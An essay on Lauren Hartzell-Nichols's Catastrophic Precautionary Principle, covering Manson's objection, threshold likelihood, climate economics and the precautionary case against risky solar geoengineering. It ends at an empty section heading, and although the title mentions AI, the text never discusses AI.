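# Hartzell-Nichols's catastrophic precautionary principle and existential risk from AI

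## Why Hartzell-Nichols limits precaution to catastrophes

Lauren Hartzell-Nichols is a philosopher affiliated with the University of Washington who writes on the ethics of climate change. In *A Climate of Risk* (2017), she defends the Catastrophic Precautionary Principle, which calls for action against threats of catastrophe before anyone can be certain of them. She also defends a procedure for applying it, the Catastrophic Precautionary Decision-Making Framework.

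Hartzell-Nichols's principle is one of many precautionary principles, according to which people should act against some kinds of threat before the threat is scientifically certain. The motive for such principles is largely historical. Regulators long disregarded the danger of asbestos because nobody had proved that it caused lung disease. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* recounts that the proof often came too late to prevent severe damage. Raffensperger, Tickner and colleagues (1998), in *The Precautionary Principle*, give smoking as their example. Many smokers quit while the link to lung cancer was still only strongly suspected, but many others had died by the time the evidence met the scientific standard for cause and effect.

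### The Rio and Wingspread statements

Two texts from the 1990s are the standard formulations of the precautionary principle. In 1992, governments at a United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro agreed that where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. In January 1998, about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and went further. They concluded that "precautionary measures should be taken" against any activity that poses a threat of harm to people's health or to the environment, even if science has not fully established cause and effect. They added that the activity's proponent, not the public, should bear the burden of proof, and that the decision process must be open and democratic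 and examine every alternative, including no action.

Rio is considerably weaker than Wingspread. It rules out only one excuse for inaction, scientific uncertainty. A government that refuses to cut emissions because of the expense, without citing scientific uncertainty, has fully complied with Rio's wording. *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004), co-written by Hartzell-Nichols, then publishing as Hartzell at Stanford, makes this criticism. Wingspread creates a duty to act, and any harm is enough to trigger it.

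The two statements nevertheless share a structure, which Turner and Hartzell take from a 2002 paper by the philosopher Neil Manson. Manson found three parts in every precautionary principle. The harm condition, which Manson calls the "damage condition", sets how bad the possible outcome must be. The knowledge condition sets how much people must know about the link between the activity and the outcome. The remedy can be anything from a ban to regulation to paying for research on alternatives. Changing any of these parts produces a different principle. Rio's harm condition is serious or irreversible damage, and its remedy is cost-effective measures. Wingspread's harm condition is any harm, and it doesn't specify what kind of measures to take.

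### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

Decision theorists distinguish three situations that "lack of certainty" can describe. Under *risk*, people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities. A fire insurer is in this position because it has records of many past fires. Under *uncertainty*, people know the possible outcomes but have no reliable probabilities for them. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson gives the example of a dying lake that might respond to iron acetate. Scientists disagree about whether the chemical will save the lake, the lake will recover without it, or the lake will die regardless, and nobody can say how likely each opinion is to be right. Under *ignorance*, people cannot even list all the outcomes. Joel Tickner, writing in the same 1998 publication as the Wingspread statement, cited a finding that 71 per cent of some 3,000 high-priority industrial chemicals lacked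 even minimal toxicity screening. A regulator deciding about one of those chemicals does not know which harms to look for.

The distinction matters because cost-benefit analysis, the usual tool of regulation, multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. When a probability is missing, the analyst has to make up a number or leave the outcome out. The journalist Michael Pollan, whom Turner and Hartzell quote, complained that in practice whatever nobody can quantify is left out of the equations and the technology goes ahead. Precautionary principles are meant for cases where probabilities are missing. Real cases seldom fit exactly into one of the three categories, though. Tanja Rechnitzer, in *Applying Reflective Equilibrium* (2022), points out that people usually have some vague sense of how likely an outcome is, which puts them somewhere between risk and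 strict uncertainty.

### Manson's objection to the "catastrophe principle"

A tempting way to write a principle for the very worst cases is to give up the demand for evidence altogether. If the outcome would be a catastrophe, surely the bare possibility of it is reason enough to act. Manson called the result the "catastrophe principle". Its harm condition is catastrophe, and its knowledge condition is mere possibility, meaning only that nothing anyone knows rules the outcome out. He then argued that it defeats itself. With fossil fuels as the example, the argument runs like this:

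1. Burning fossil fuels might possibly end in human extinction, so the principle demands a remedy, say a drastic cut in their use.
2. The cut is itself an activity with consequences. It might possibly bring on an economic collapse, the collapse a nuclear war, and the war a nuclear winter that nobody survives. The story is far-fetched, but nothing anyone knows rules it out.
3. The cut therefore meets the same two conditions as the burning did, and the principle demands a remedy against it, namely not making the cut.
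4. The principle thus forbids the very measure it demands.

Nothing here depends on fossil fuels. With a little imagination anyone can tell a story of this kind about any remedy whatever.

An obvious repair is to add an exception for remedies that might themselves cause a catastrophe. A student essay, *Final paper for PHIL321*, which quotes Manson at some length, explains why this fails. If mere possibility is the standard, nobody can ever rule out that a remedy will turn out catastrophic. The exception therefore always applies, and the amended principle never requires anything, though it may no longer contradict itself.

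Blaise Pascal made a similar argument in the seventeenth century. He held that a prudent person should try to believe in God even without sufficient evidence, because any chance of an infinite reward, however small, outweighs every finite drawback of belief. Turner and Hartzell read this as a precautionary argument in which Christian faith is the remedy and eternal suffering is the catastrophe. The classic "many gods" objection is that Pascal considered only one god. For all anyone knows, there is a god who rewards people for fitting their beliefs to the evidence and punishes those who took up a faith to avoid future harm, which would make belief the dangerous option.

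Philosophers still dispute how much the many gods objection damages Pascal's wager, and Craig Duncan, in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, rejects its most ambitious version. One defence of the wager is that some gods are likelier than others. A defender of the catastrophe principle cannot make a similar reply, because the principle's knowledge condition requires only that a catastrophe be possible, and mere possibility does not come in degrees. Someone who replies that runaway warming is a more credible route to disaster than a nuclear war over emission cuts has replaced that condition with a stricter one. So the objection is, if anything, more damaging to the catastrophe principle than to the wager.

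Restricting a principle to catastrophes does not by itself answer Manson's objection, because the principle Manson criticizes already has that restriction. That principle fails because of its knowledge condition. In *Precautions & nature*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a related objection to strong precautionary principles in general. He argues that regulation always creates risks of its own, so a principle that reacts to every risk forbids regulation, inaction and everything in between. A high harm condition does help against Sunstein's objection, because most side effects of regulation are not catastrophes.

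### What the Wingspread statement leaves open

Turner and Hartzell tested the Wingspread statement because it seemed safe from Manson's objection. It requires a "threat", which sounds like more than a bare possibility. They tried to make each part precise and found that every improvement brought a new difficulty.

Turner and Hartzell began by asking who should pay for precautions. Precaution always requires some sacrifice, even when it means abstaining, but the sentence "precautionary measures should be taken" doesn't specify who should take them. The Wingspread participants placed the burden of proof on proponents, but having to show that a product is safe is different from having to pay for the precautions. Turner and Hartzell therefore rewrote the principle so that the duty falls on whoever is doing or contributing to the risky activity. It can still be hard to tell who is contributing.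 A company that develops genetically modified seed contributes to the spread of genetically modified food, but it is much less clear whether a shopper who buys an unlabelled product does, or an official who fails to regulate it.

A second gap is that the statement protects both human health and the environment but has no provision for conflicts between them. Advocates of genetically modified crops argue that the crops will relieve hunger, while some opponents fear long-term ecological damage. If both are right, a measure that protects either health or the environment harms the other. Turner and Hartzell considered splitting the principle into one for human health and one for the environment. They concluded that anyone who accepts both principles would still face much the same problem and have to decide which aim comes first.

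The hardest question was what counts as a threat of harm. On a lax reading, the slightest indication of the slightest harm is enough, so every activity that carries any risk counts as a threat, even using a little weed killer in a kitchen garden. Early hunches about harm are also often wrong. People thought forest fires were always bad for the environment until ecologists learned otherwise. A strict reading requires preliminary evidence that the activity would have the suspected effect, and some reason to think the effect would be quite harmful. Someone then has to decide how much evidence is enough, and if they set the bar too high, the principle no longer applies to the unsettled cases it was written for.

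Even when there is clearly a threat, the principle sets no limit on how much precaution to take. A "precautionary measure" can mean abstaining from the activity, making the harm less likely, reducing its extent, or arranging in advance to repair it, and after any of these, one more step would nearly always reduce the danger a little further. Turner and Hartzell tried adding that measures must be cost-effective, as the Rio Declaration does. But finding the most cost-effective measure requires understanding the causes and comparing costs with benefits, and people turned to precaution because they could not do that. Requiring less evidence before the duty applies therefore makes the duty harder to fulfil, because people know less about which measures to take.

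They concluded that the principle could not gain precision without losing plausibility, and they suspected that its appeal depends on its vagueness. Vagueness may help it unite people who care about the environment and distrust cost-benefit analysis, but it makes it worse as a moral principle or a decision rule, because it gives no definite answer about any particular case. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they held that the various formulations have no common core, but this is not quite right. They accepted Manson's three-part structure but denied that anyone had found a satisfactory way to fill it in.

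### Many principles instead of one

Nine years later, Hartzell-Nichols argued for keeping precautionary principles despite that verdict, which looks like a reason to give up on them. In *From 'the' Precautionary Principle to Precautionary Principles* (2013), she argued that there is no single precautionary principle and that people should stop writing as if there were. In her view, people can still speak of precaution, or of a precautionary approach, in a general way, but they should formulate and defend distinct principles of limited scope and work out case by case what each requires.

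The failures identified in 2004 help explain why narrower precautionary principles might work better. A principle as broad as Wingspread has to apply one standard of evidence and one idea of proportionate cost to a gardener's weed killer, escaped transgenic fish and global warming. No single standard suits all three, because requiring strong evidence would delay action against the gravest threats until it was too late, while accepting weak evidence would force the gardener to stop using weed killer. If a principle's scope is settled first, its standard can be chosen to fit the threats it covers.

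When the possible loss is catastrophic, it is easier to justify a costly precaution that may later prove unnecessary. Ordinary methods of assessing risk are also weakest for catastrophes. Rechnitzer reports the economist Alan Randall's point that those methods depend on the law of large numbers, while catastrophes are singular events. Insurers can learn from thousands of house fires, but there will never be a comparable record of climate collapses. The philosopher Henry Shue, in an endorsement of *A Climate of Risk*, credits the book with showing that leading economic estimates of the damage from carbon emissions mask the danger of catastrophe.

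A principle limited to catastrophes gives no guidance on lesser harms, so the gardener must use another principle or do without one. Separate principles can also conflict, as the attempt to separate health from the environment had already shown. A principle for catastrophes avoids this problem better than most, since avoiding a catastrophe will usually outweigh whatever a principle for smaller harms protects. Other philosophers prefer to keep one general principle and adjust its parts to each case.

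A principle limited to catastrophes still has to fill all three of Manson's blanks. Its harm condition must define catastrophe narrowly enough that people cannot apply the word to any loss they dread. Its knowledge condition must require more than mere possibility but less than proof, so that it excludes the story in which emission cuts lead to nuclear winter but includes threats to which nobody can assign a probability. Its remedy must limit costs without relying on those missing probabilities, and must specify who has to act.

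Hartzell-Nichols's principle must also exclude remedies that themselves threaten catastrophe. In the catastrophe principle, this exception was useless because it excluded every remedy. With a stricter knowledge condition that applies to remedies as well as to the original threat, it excludes some and allows others. Hartzell-Nichols had already applied the exception in *Precaution and Solar Radiation Management* (2012), where she argued that a scheme to cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight cannot be an appropriate precaution against climate change if it threatens catastrophe. But if every available measure credibly threatens a catastrophe, and so does doing nothing, the exception leaves no acceptable precaution, and people would need some other way to choose.

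## What counts as a catastrophe, what must be known and what must be done

The Catastrophic Precautionary Principle holds that people should take appropriate precautionary measures against threats of catastrophe. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists eight conditions that specify what this means, in three groups that match Manson's harm condition, knowledge condition and remedy.

The encyclopedia and Rechnitzer both call Hartzell-Nichols's principle the "Catastrophic Harm" principle, but it differs from an older proposal of that name. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) argued that precautions against the worst case make sense whenever catastrophic outcomes are possible, whereas Hartzell-Nichols requires more than possibility. Part of Sunstein's argument was that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a catastrophic loss (its size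 multiplied by its probability).

### The harm condition

Hartzell-Nichols wrote the principle for climate change. Few climate scientists expect warming to kill everyone, so a principle that covers climate change must count disasters well short of human extinction as catastrophes.

The threshold for catastrophe affects how easily the principle can be applied. Baum (2024), in *Climate Change, Uncertainty, and Global Catastrophic Risk*, describes a continuing dispute among researchers over whether climate change gravely threatens civilization or will have fairly mild effects. If only the collapse of civilization counted as a catastrophe, nobody could apply the principle to climate change without first taking a side. A lower threshold, such as massive loss of life, avoids most of that dispute, since floods and famines could kill enormous numbers of people even if civilization survived.

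The harm condition also raises the question of who is harmed. Hartzell-Nichols treats climate change as a matter of imposed risk, because our way of life endangers both ourselves and others, many of them in future generations. This raises the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit made famous in the 1980s. Suppose a government must choose between cutting emissions sharply and carrying on as before. The choice affects where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, so after a century or two the two policies will have produced entirely different populations. Someone born into the hotter world therefore cannot complain that the high-emission policy made them worse off, because they would never have existed under the other policy. If their life is still worth living, it is hard to say whom the policy harmed.

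Hartzell-Nichols addresses the non-identity problem in an appendix, "Getting Around the Non-Identity Problem". A principle like hers can avoid the problem in several ways. Some of the people at risk are already alive, and the problem does not arise for them. For people not yet born, the harm condition concerns how bad the outcome would be, and anyone can judge that a famine is catastrophic without knowing who will starve in it. An action can also wrong people without making them worse off than they would otherwise have been. In *Sleepwalking Into Lock-in?*, McKinnon assumes that any acceptable theory of duties to future people will forbid recklessly endangering their access to water, food and shelter.

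None of this solves the problem. McKinnon openly assumes the duty she needs, and someone who believes that an act is wrong only if it makes a particular person worse off will reject it. But that person must also accept that a policy which ruins the world in 200 years wrongs nobody living then, provided their lives are at least barely worth living, and most people find that harder to believe than McKinnon's assumption.

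### A mechanism instead of a probability

The knowledge condition does not require a precise probability. In its place, Hartzell-Nichols adopted a test that Henry Shue had proposed in the essay "Deadly Delays, Saving Opportunities". Shue (2015), in *Uncertainty as the Reason for Action*, restates the essay's argument that people must act promptly and vigorously when a threat has three features:

1. *Massive loss.* The possible losses are massive.
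2. *Threshold likelihood.* The losses are significantly likely, even if nobody can specify a precise probability, because scientists understand the mechanism that would cause them and the conditions for that mechanism are accumulating.
3. *Non-excessive costs.* Prevention does not cost too much, given the size of the possible losses and the other important demands on people's resources.

Hartzell-Nichols adopted the second feature, threshold likelihood, which has a theoretical part (understanding the mechanism of harm) and an observational part (seeing that the conditions for it are accumulating). For example, a driver on a mountain road may not be able to put a number on the chance that the brakes will fail on the next descent, but if the driver knows how brakes fail and can see that the pads are nearly gone, that is enough reason to stop at a garage.

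Shue argues that the case for precaution doesn't depend on knowing a disaster's probability, because an unknown probability may be high. When the losses would be terrible enough, that possibility is unacceptable, so people should bring the likelihood as close to zero as they can. They may stop when further reductions become inordinately expensive, or when compelling evidence shows that the probability was low all along.

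Critics may reply that nobody can know that a probability exceeds a threshold without knowing the probability itself. McKinnon answers by distinguishing exact judgements from accurate ones. The driver's judgement that the brakes are dangerous is inexact but may well be accurate.

Shue calls threshold likelihood the "anti-paranoia requirement", and it excludes the far-fetched stories behind Manson's objection. Nobody can point to accumulating conditions by which emission cuts are bringing on a nuclear war. But it also excludes some threats that may be real, so the principle covers uncertainty much better than ignorance. For example, an industrial chemical that nobody has screened for toxicity has no known mechanism of harm, so it fails the test however much damage it might eventually do.

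Meeting both halves of the test also doesn't establish that a loss is significantly likely. Brake pads start wearing down on the first day, so the mechanism is understood and the conditions for failure are already accumulating, yet a driver with new pads has no reason to visit a garage. People also need some idea of how far the process has gone and how far it has to go before something breaks.

### What makes a precaution appropriate

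Hartzell-Nichols excludes remedies that threaten catastrophe, but the reason she gave in 2012 applies only where there are safer alternatives. In a passage that McKinnon quotes, she rejects solar geoengineering schemes that threaten catastrophe "since there are other precautionary measures", namely mitigation (cutting emissions) and adaptation (preparing for the changes that come anyway), which could greatly reduce or even eliminate the threat from climate change.

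Hartzell-Nichols disagrees with Shue about cost. According to Shue, who cites the manuscript of her book, she thinks it is a mistake to build cost into the principle and would consider it only when people decide how to implement their precautions. Shue wants a sufficient condition for action, so the question of cost has to be settled before a threat can meet it. Hartzell-Nichols proposes a prima facie principle, which creates a real duty that weightier moral considerations can still override.

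If the only known way to prevent a catastrophe would impoverish a billion people, the threat would probably fail Shue's cost condition, and his test would then give no guidance. Under Hartzell-Nichols's principle, there would still be a duty to take precautions, and people would have to decide whether the poverty overrides it. If it did, they would still have a reason to look for a cheaper measure. Her principle also makes it harder for an industry to deny that a threat calls for precaution by exaggerating the cost. The drawback is that showing that her principle applies settles less than showing that a threat passes Shue's test. Two governments could agree that a threat meets all her conditions and still disagree completely about how much to spend on it.

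### The decision-making framework

People use the Catastrophic Precautionary Decision-Making Framework to determine whether a threat meets the principle's conditions and, if it does, which precautions to take. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy names four of its steps.

Decision-makers begin by using all available sources of information. This matters most when evidence is limited, because a regulator who considers only one kind of study may miss the first signs of danger. For a threat like a melting ice sheet, useful sources include computer models, measurements of the ice and records of past climates. When these sources disagree, decision-makers can use the disagreement to judge how much is known.

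They then assess how likely the harmful outcomes are under different scenarios. This is easier than estimating their overall probabilities, which the knowledge condition does not require. Nobody can say how likely a metre of sea-level rise is without predicting how much fuel people will burn, and that depends partly on the decision at hand. Scientists can more easily say which outcomes become likelier if emissions double and which if they fall by half. Even rough comparisons can be useful. They also help with the weakness in the test of threshold likelihood, because they give some idea of how close each course of action would bring people to the point of failure.

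The next step is to identify every available precaution and how effective each would be. If only one precaution is listed, it looks unavoidable, even though there may be a safer one. Applying the condition against creating new catastrophes depends on whether there is.

Finally, decision-makers name the actors who should take the measures. Turner and Hartzell had looked for a general rule about who must act, but people using the framework decide this separately for each threat, when they know more about who is causing it and who can stop it.

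Tickner had proposed a similar procedure in 2001, with six steps from defining the problem to choosing precautions. Critics complain that such procedures contain so many legal, moral and practical requirements that no recognizable principle remains. Hartzell-Nichols is less open to this complaint because her principle states the duty, while a separate framework helps people find out what the duty involves in a particular case. Much still depends on judgement, so two panels could follow all four steps conscientiously and reach different conclusions about the same threat.

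### The criticism of climate economics

Governments already decide how much to spend on climate change by comparing the cost of avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide with the social cost of carbon, which is economists' estimate of the money value of the damage done by one additional tonne. Hartzell-Nichols examines three versions of this approach, one by William Nordhaus, one by Nicholas Stern, and one by Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman. According to Shue, Hartzell-Nichols finds that the estimates in all three mask the danger of catastrophe and so come out too low.

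Nordhaus and Stern disagree most famously about discounting, which means giving future losses less weight than present ones. Stern's 2006 review for the British government used a rate of about 1.4 per cent a year, while Nordhaus has generally used 4 per cent or more. At 4 per cent, a loss of a trillion dollars 200 years from now counts as about 400 million dollars today, while at 1.4 per cent it counts as about 62 billion, more than 150 times as much. McKinnon objects that the usual assumptions behind discount rates cannot be justified to anyone who takes the interests of future people seriously.

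A lower discount rate gives distant catastrophes more weight, but only if they are included in the calculation, and economists still need a probability for each one. If a disaster would destroy a thousand trillion dollars of value, the expected loss is one trillion dollars at a probability of 0.1 per cent and 50 trillion at 5 per cent. When economists cannot distinguish between those probabilities on the evidence, their estimate depends mostly on which one they choose.

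This criticism is hardest to apply to Wagner and Weitzman, because they put catastrophe at the centre of their analysis. Weitzman showed in 2009 that if the probability of extreme warming falls more slowly than the damage rises, the expected loss has no upper limit. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis then gives no usable answer unless someone caps how bad things can get, and the result depends heavily on the cap. Weitzman thought this might support a kind of precautionary principle, so on this point his work is closer to an argument for Hartzell-Nichols's approach than to a rival of it. They still differ over whether to keep repairing the calculation or, as she proposes, to decide without it whether precaution is due.

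Her approach still needs economists' work. Because she postpones considering cost until the implementation stage, someone must then compare expensive measures with cheap ones, and will want to know what each would achieve. Economists can often answer that even when they cannot put a price on the catastrophe itself, for example by finding the cheapest way to meet a given limit on emissions.

### Climate change under the three conditions

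The year 2024 was the warmest on record, about 1.55 °C above the late nineteenth-century average, according to the World Meteorological Organization. In November 2025, the United Nations Environment Programme projected warming of about 2.8 °C this century under current policies, or 2.3 to 2.5 °C if governments fully carry out their pledges. These are central estimates, and warming could be higher if the climate is more sensitive to carbon dioxide than expected.

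The melting of the West Antarctic ice sheet is a good test of the harm condition. It would raise the sea by about three metres and flood land where hundreds of millions of people now live, but over centuries, so many of them or their descendants could move. Whether it is a catastrophe depends partly on how fast it happens and whether anyone takes in the migrants. Still, losing so many coastal cities would be a catastrophe in any ordinary sense of the word, and it is only one of the dangers of warming.

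The knowledge condition is easier to settle. John Tyndall reported in 1861 that carbon dioxide absorbs a surprising amount of radiation. Its concentration in the air has risen from about 280 parts per million before industrialization to about 424 in 2024, and it is still rising. Scientists also understand how warm seawater melts the ice sheet's floating shelves from below, which lets the glaciers behind them flow faster into the sea. In 1978, the glaciologist J. H. Mercer suggested that the loss of the West Antarctic ice would probably be the first disastrous result of burning fossil fuels. Projections of warming have fallen somewhat over the past decade. This bears on how bad the outcome is likely to be, but it hardly affects the knowledge condition, which depends on whether we understand the mechanism and whether the conditions for it are accumulating.

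The ice sheet also shows how precaution can come too late. In 2007, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change thought a collapse unlikely in the twenty-first century. Seven years later, glaciologists reported evidence that the retreat of several of the sheet's glaciers might already be irreversible. Shue concluded that the collapse was certain and would probably take 200 to 300 years. The evidence didn't support that certainty, since one of the papers Shue cited describes a collapse as only "potentially under way", and in a single glacier basin. But Shue's main point still holds. The last chance to prevent a disaster can pass, perhaps unnoticed, decades or centuries before the disaster begins. Shue credits Hartzell-Nichols's manuscript with helping to make the importance of this clear. It is a strong reason not to wait for a precise probability, since by the time scientists can calculate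 one, it may be too late to prevent the disaster.

The remedy condition allows both mitigation and adaptation. Rapid emission cuts could cause hardship, particularly in poor countries that depend on cheap fuel, but there is no well-understood mechanism by which they would cause a catastrophe. The right mix of mitigation and adaptation for the ice sheet depends on facts still in dispute. If its collapse is already unstoppable, emission cuts cannot save it, though they may slow the melting and protect other ice, and coastal countries will need to prepare for higher seas.

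The remaining questions are cost and responsibility. McKinnon takes it as obvious that preventing dangerous warming would not be excessively expensive. Shue argues the point a little further, conceding that it is unfair for the present generation to carry so much of the burden. But Shue thinks the burden is lighter than people often believe, and the unfairness too small to excuse anyone from bearing it. Shue also holds that political leaders have had no excuse for ignorance since about 1990, when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reported that merely stabilizing the concentration of carbon dioxide would require immediate emission cuts of more than 60 per cent. Governments are therefore obvious candidates for the framework's list of responsible actors, though deciding how to divide the work among them is harder than identifying them.

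## Solar geoengineering, rival principles and the main objections

Because governments have been slow to cut emissions, some scientists want to study ways of cooling the Earth directly. The best-known proposal is stratospheric aerosol injection, in which aircraft or balloons would spray tiny reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, imitating the cooling effect of a large volcanic eruption. Another would use ships to spray fine droplets of sea water into clouds to brighten them. Both are forms of solar geoengineering, which does not remove carbon dioxide from the air, so the oceans would keep acidifying.

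### The 2012 argument

Hartzell-Nichols considered in 2012 whether such schemes could count as precautions against climate change. Set out in steps, her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Climate change threatens catastrophe, so people should take appropriate precautions against it.
2. A measure that itself threatens catastrophe is not an appropriate precaution against another threat of catastrophe.
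3. Some forms of solar geoengineering threaten catastrophe.
4. Those forms are therefore not appropriate precautions against climate change.
5. Research is appropriate only insofar as it aims to find out whether any form would avoid creating new threats of catastrophe or making existing ones worse.

The second step can be questioned, because someone who exchanges a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe for a 1 per cent chance of an equally bad one has reduced the danger, which is what precautions are for. Hartzell-Nichols excluded such exchanges because mitigation and adaptation were safer, so the second step needs a different defence when no safe option is left.

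Hartzell-Nichols's condition on research conflicts with the most popular argument for researching geoengineering. Gardiner (2010), in *Is “Arming the Future” with Geoengineering Really the Lesser Evil?*, calls this the "Arm the Future" argument. Its advocates fear that governments will not cut emissions in time, and that people later this century might then have to choose between a climate catastrophe and geoengineering. They argue that geoengineering would be the lesser evil, so scientists should start work now to have it ready. Her condition rules out this reason for research, because the argument would justify developing a scheme that everyone expects to be dangerous. The condition would presumably allow a study of which particles do the least damage to the ozone layer.

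The two kinds of research are hard to separate in practice. Gardiner points out that big projects tend to get finished once started, partly because they create institutions to promote them, and that any government can read the published results. McKinnon, in *Sleepwalking Into Lock-in?*, concludes that research cannot itself count as a precaution unless there are provisions to detect, slow or stop a slide towards deployment.

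### Termination shock

The best evidence for the third step is termination shock. Aerosols fall out of the stratosphere within a few years, while much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. If the spraying stopped suddenly, the warming that the particles had masked would arrive quickly, leaving people and ecosystems little time to adapt. *Double catastrophe* (Baum and colleagues, 2013) describes a scenario in which a pandemic or nuclear war causes society to collapse, nobody can keep up the spraying, and the survivors then face rapid warming as well.

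The geoengineering researchers Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued in 2018 that "relatively simple" policies could keep the risk small. They held that ending a scheme with a cooling effect below 0.1 °C would cause no significant shock, and that operators could end a larger one safely by taking fifty years to phase out each degree of cooling. Even after a sudden stop, operators would have a few months to resume spraying aerosols. Parker and Irvine therefore recommended spreading the equipment across many countries, keeping spares and guarding the sites. They also calculated that world output would have to fall by over 90 per cent before upkeep cost the twenty largest economies more than 1 per cent of their remaining output.

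McKinnon, in *The Panglossian politics of the geoclique*, criticizes the politics of this proposal. Dispersal doesn't help if each country makes a different part. If China makes the drones and Russia the nozzles, an earthquake in China can stop the whole system. A complete second system would at least double the cost. A country with its own spare equipment would have a motive to sabotage the shared system and take control of the world's temperature. On affordability, McKinnon replies that governments have failed to take many climate measures they could easily afford.

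The sabotage story is speculative, since the saboteur would also suffer from the shock if its own equipment failed. But McKinnon's case is easier to make than Parker and Irvine's, because theirs depends on cooperation lasting for many decades, possibly centuries, and a single long interruption would cause the shock.

Tang and Kemp (2021), in *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, reviewed how aerosol injection could contribute to a global catastrophe. Like Hartzell-Nichols, they looked for plausible dangers rather than merely possible ones. They found no known ecological effect that seemed remotely capable of causing a catastrophe directly, though they could not exclude an unforeseen tipping point. They were most concerned about termination shock, which they classed as a latent risk, one that lies dormant until another disaster triggers it. Its size depends on how much warming the aerosols mask. A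 small, well-coordinated scheme would carry negligible risk, but they thought it optimistic to expect one. They did not try to establish whether geoengineering would be worse than climate change.

Hartzell-Nichols's knowledge condition fits this evidence well. Scientists understand how termination shock would happen, and the conditions for it build up each year that emissions continue under a layer of aerosols. A scheme that masks several degrees of warming therefore meets the knowledge condition, while one that masks a tenth of a degree does not. The harm condition also makes some difference, because a lower threshold for catastrophe excludes more forms of geoengineering. Tang and Kemp reserve the term "global catastrophic risk" for threats that could kill at least a tenth of humanity, so a disaster that killed 500 million people would fall short. Hartzell-Nichols's threshold has to be lower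 than that to cover climate change.

The third step is therefore true of some schemes and probably false of others. Someone could accept her whole argument and still support a very small scheme if there were good reasons to think it would stay small.

### When every option is dangerous

Svoboda (2015), in *Geoengineering, Agent-Regret, and the Lesser of Two Evils Argument*, sets out the case for geoengineering if governments delay until emission cuts can no longer prevent a catastrophe. The argument is that all the options would then likely be bad, that people who must choose among bad options ought to choose the best of them, and that solar geoengineering is likely to be the best. Freiman (2022), in *Picking Our Poison*, defends a conditional version, in which people ought to geoengineer if they are forced to choose between catastrophic environmental harm and the less harmful option of geoengineering.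 Freiman adds that the chance of unforeseen harm cannot settle whether to geoengineer, because unchecked climate change could cause unforeseen harm too.

Gardiner resists this reasoning, mainly by questioning whether the choice is forced. People who expect an emergency can try to prevent it, for instance with a crash programme to develop cheap clean energy. They can also prepare in other ways, such as stockpiling solar panels or setting up an international programme for refugees. If they cause the emergency themselves, they owe its victims more than research into a dangerous remedy. Gardiner compares the reasoning to that of a family that takes its children out of school and trains them for combat, because climate chaos might one day force it to fight for survival and fighting is better than starving. Most people would think this family was evading its responsibilities.

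These points count against starting research now, but they do not bear on Freiman's conditional, which assumes that the choice is forced. Gardiner's other objection applies even to a forced choice. It is that some acts may be so bad that people should refuse to consider them, or may permanently mar the lives of those who perform them, even when every alternative is worse. Gardiner's example is the novel *Sophie's Choice*, whose heroine gives up one child to the Nazis because they would otherwise kill both.

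Svoboda takes seriously the possibility that such an emergency is a true moral dilemma, in which every option is wrong, but sees a serious drawback in this view. It implies that there is nothing people ought to do, even if one option would cause far less harm than the rest. Svoboda proposes instead that people ought to take the least harmful option and regret both it and the failures that made it necessary. This proposal preserves most of what is persuasive in Gardiner's objection while still guiding action.

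Hartzell-Nichols's best reply is to accept Freiman's conditional. She concludes that dangerous geoengineering is not an appropriate precaution, but it does not follow that nobody may ever use it. Other moral considerations can override her principle, so people can choose the lesser evil when no appropriate precaution is left. The distinction still matters in practice, because a government that regarded its aerosols as an appropriate precaution might think it had done its duty, whereas one that regarded them as a lesser evil would still have to make it safe to stop spraying. The reply is consistent, but it means that people must look beyond her principle for guidance in the emergency they most fear.

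A related difficulty arises even before an emergency. In *Geoengineering, the Precautionary Principle, and the Search For Climate Safety*, Davies and Vinders (2025) criticize a 2024 report by the European Commission's scientific advisers, who examined the risks of solar geoengineering but not the risk of being unprepared if emission cuts fail. In their view, the advisers confused the safety of an outcome with the chance of achieving it. The same criticism applies to Hartzell-Nichols's argument, since mitigation may be a safe alternative, but only if it happens.

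She could answer that governments should not cite their own expected failure as a reason for a riskier policy. That is a good answer to a large emitter, which could cut its emissions, but a much weaker one to a low-lying country that has emitted very little and can't make anyone else stop.

### A worked comparison

An example with invented numbers shows where Hartzell-Nichols's principle departs from maximin, which selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and from expected value, which selects the option with the smallest expected loss. In the example, losses are in arbitrary units, any loss above 500 is a catastrophe, and each catastrophic outcome meets her knowledge condition.

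| Option | Possible losses (probability) | Expected loss | Hartzell-Nichols | Maximin | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash programme of emission cuts | 40 (90%) or 50 (10%) | 41 | Appropriate | 1st | 2nd |
| Gradual emission cuts | 10 (90%) or 1,000 (10%) | 109 | Allowed but inadequate | 2nd | 3rd |
| Heavy aerosol cooling | 5 (99%) or 2,000 (1%) | 25 | Excluded | 3rd | 1st |

With all three options available, her principle and maximin both favour the crash programme, while expected value favours aerosols. But if the chance of termination shock is 2 per cent instead of 1, the expected loss from aerosols rises to about 45, and the crash programme then has the lower expected loss. Nobody can estimate the chance of a war or a collapse decades from now that precisely, which is a strong argument for a principle that doesn't need the figure.

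Now suppose that the crash programme is no longer possible. Expected value still favours aerosols unless the chance of termination shock exceeds about 5 per cent. Maximin favours gradual cuts, because a loss of 1,000 is better than a loss of 2,000. Her principle gives an awkward result, because gradual cuts create no new threat, and so are not excluded by the exception, but leave a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. If people treat gradual cuts as the only permitted precaution, they accept a chance of catastrophe ten times as high as with aerosols, though the catastrophe would be half as large. If they reject gradual cuts as inadequate, they have no permitted precaution left.

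### Sunstein, Gardiner and Steel

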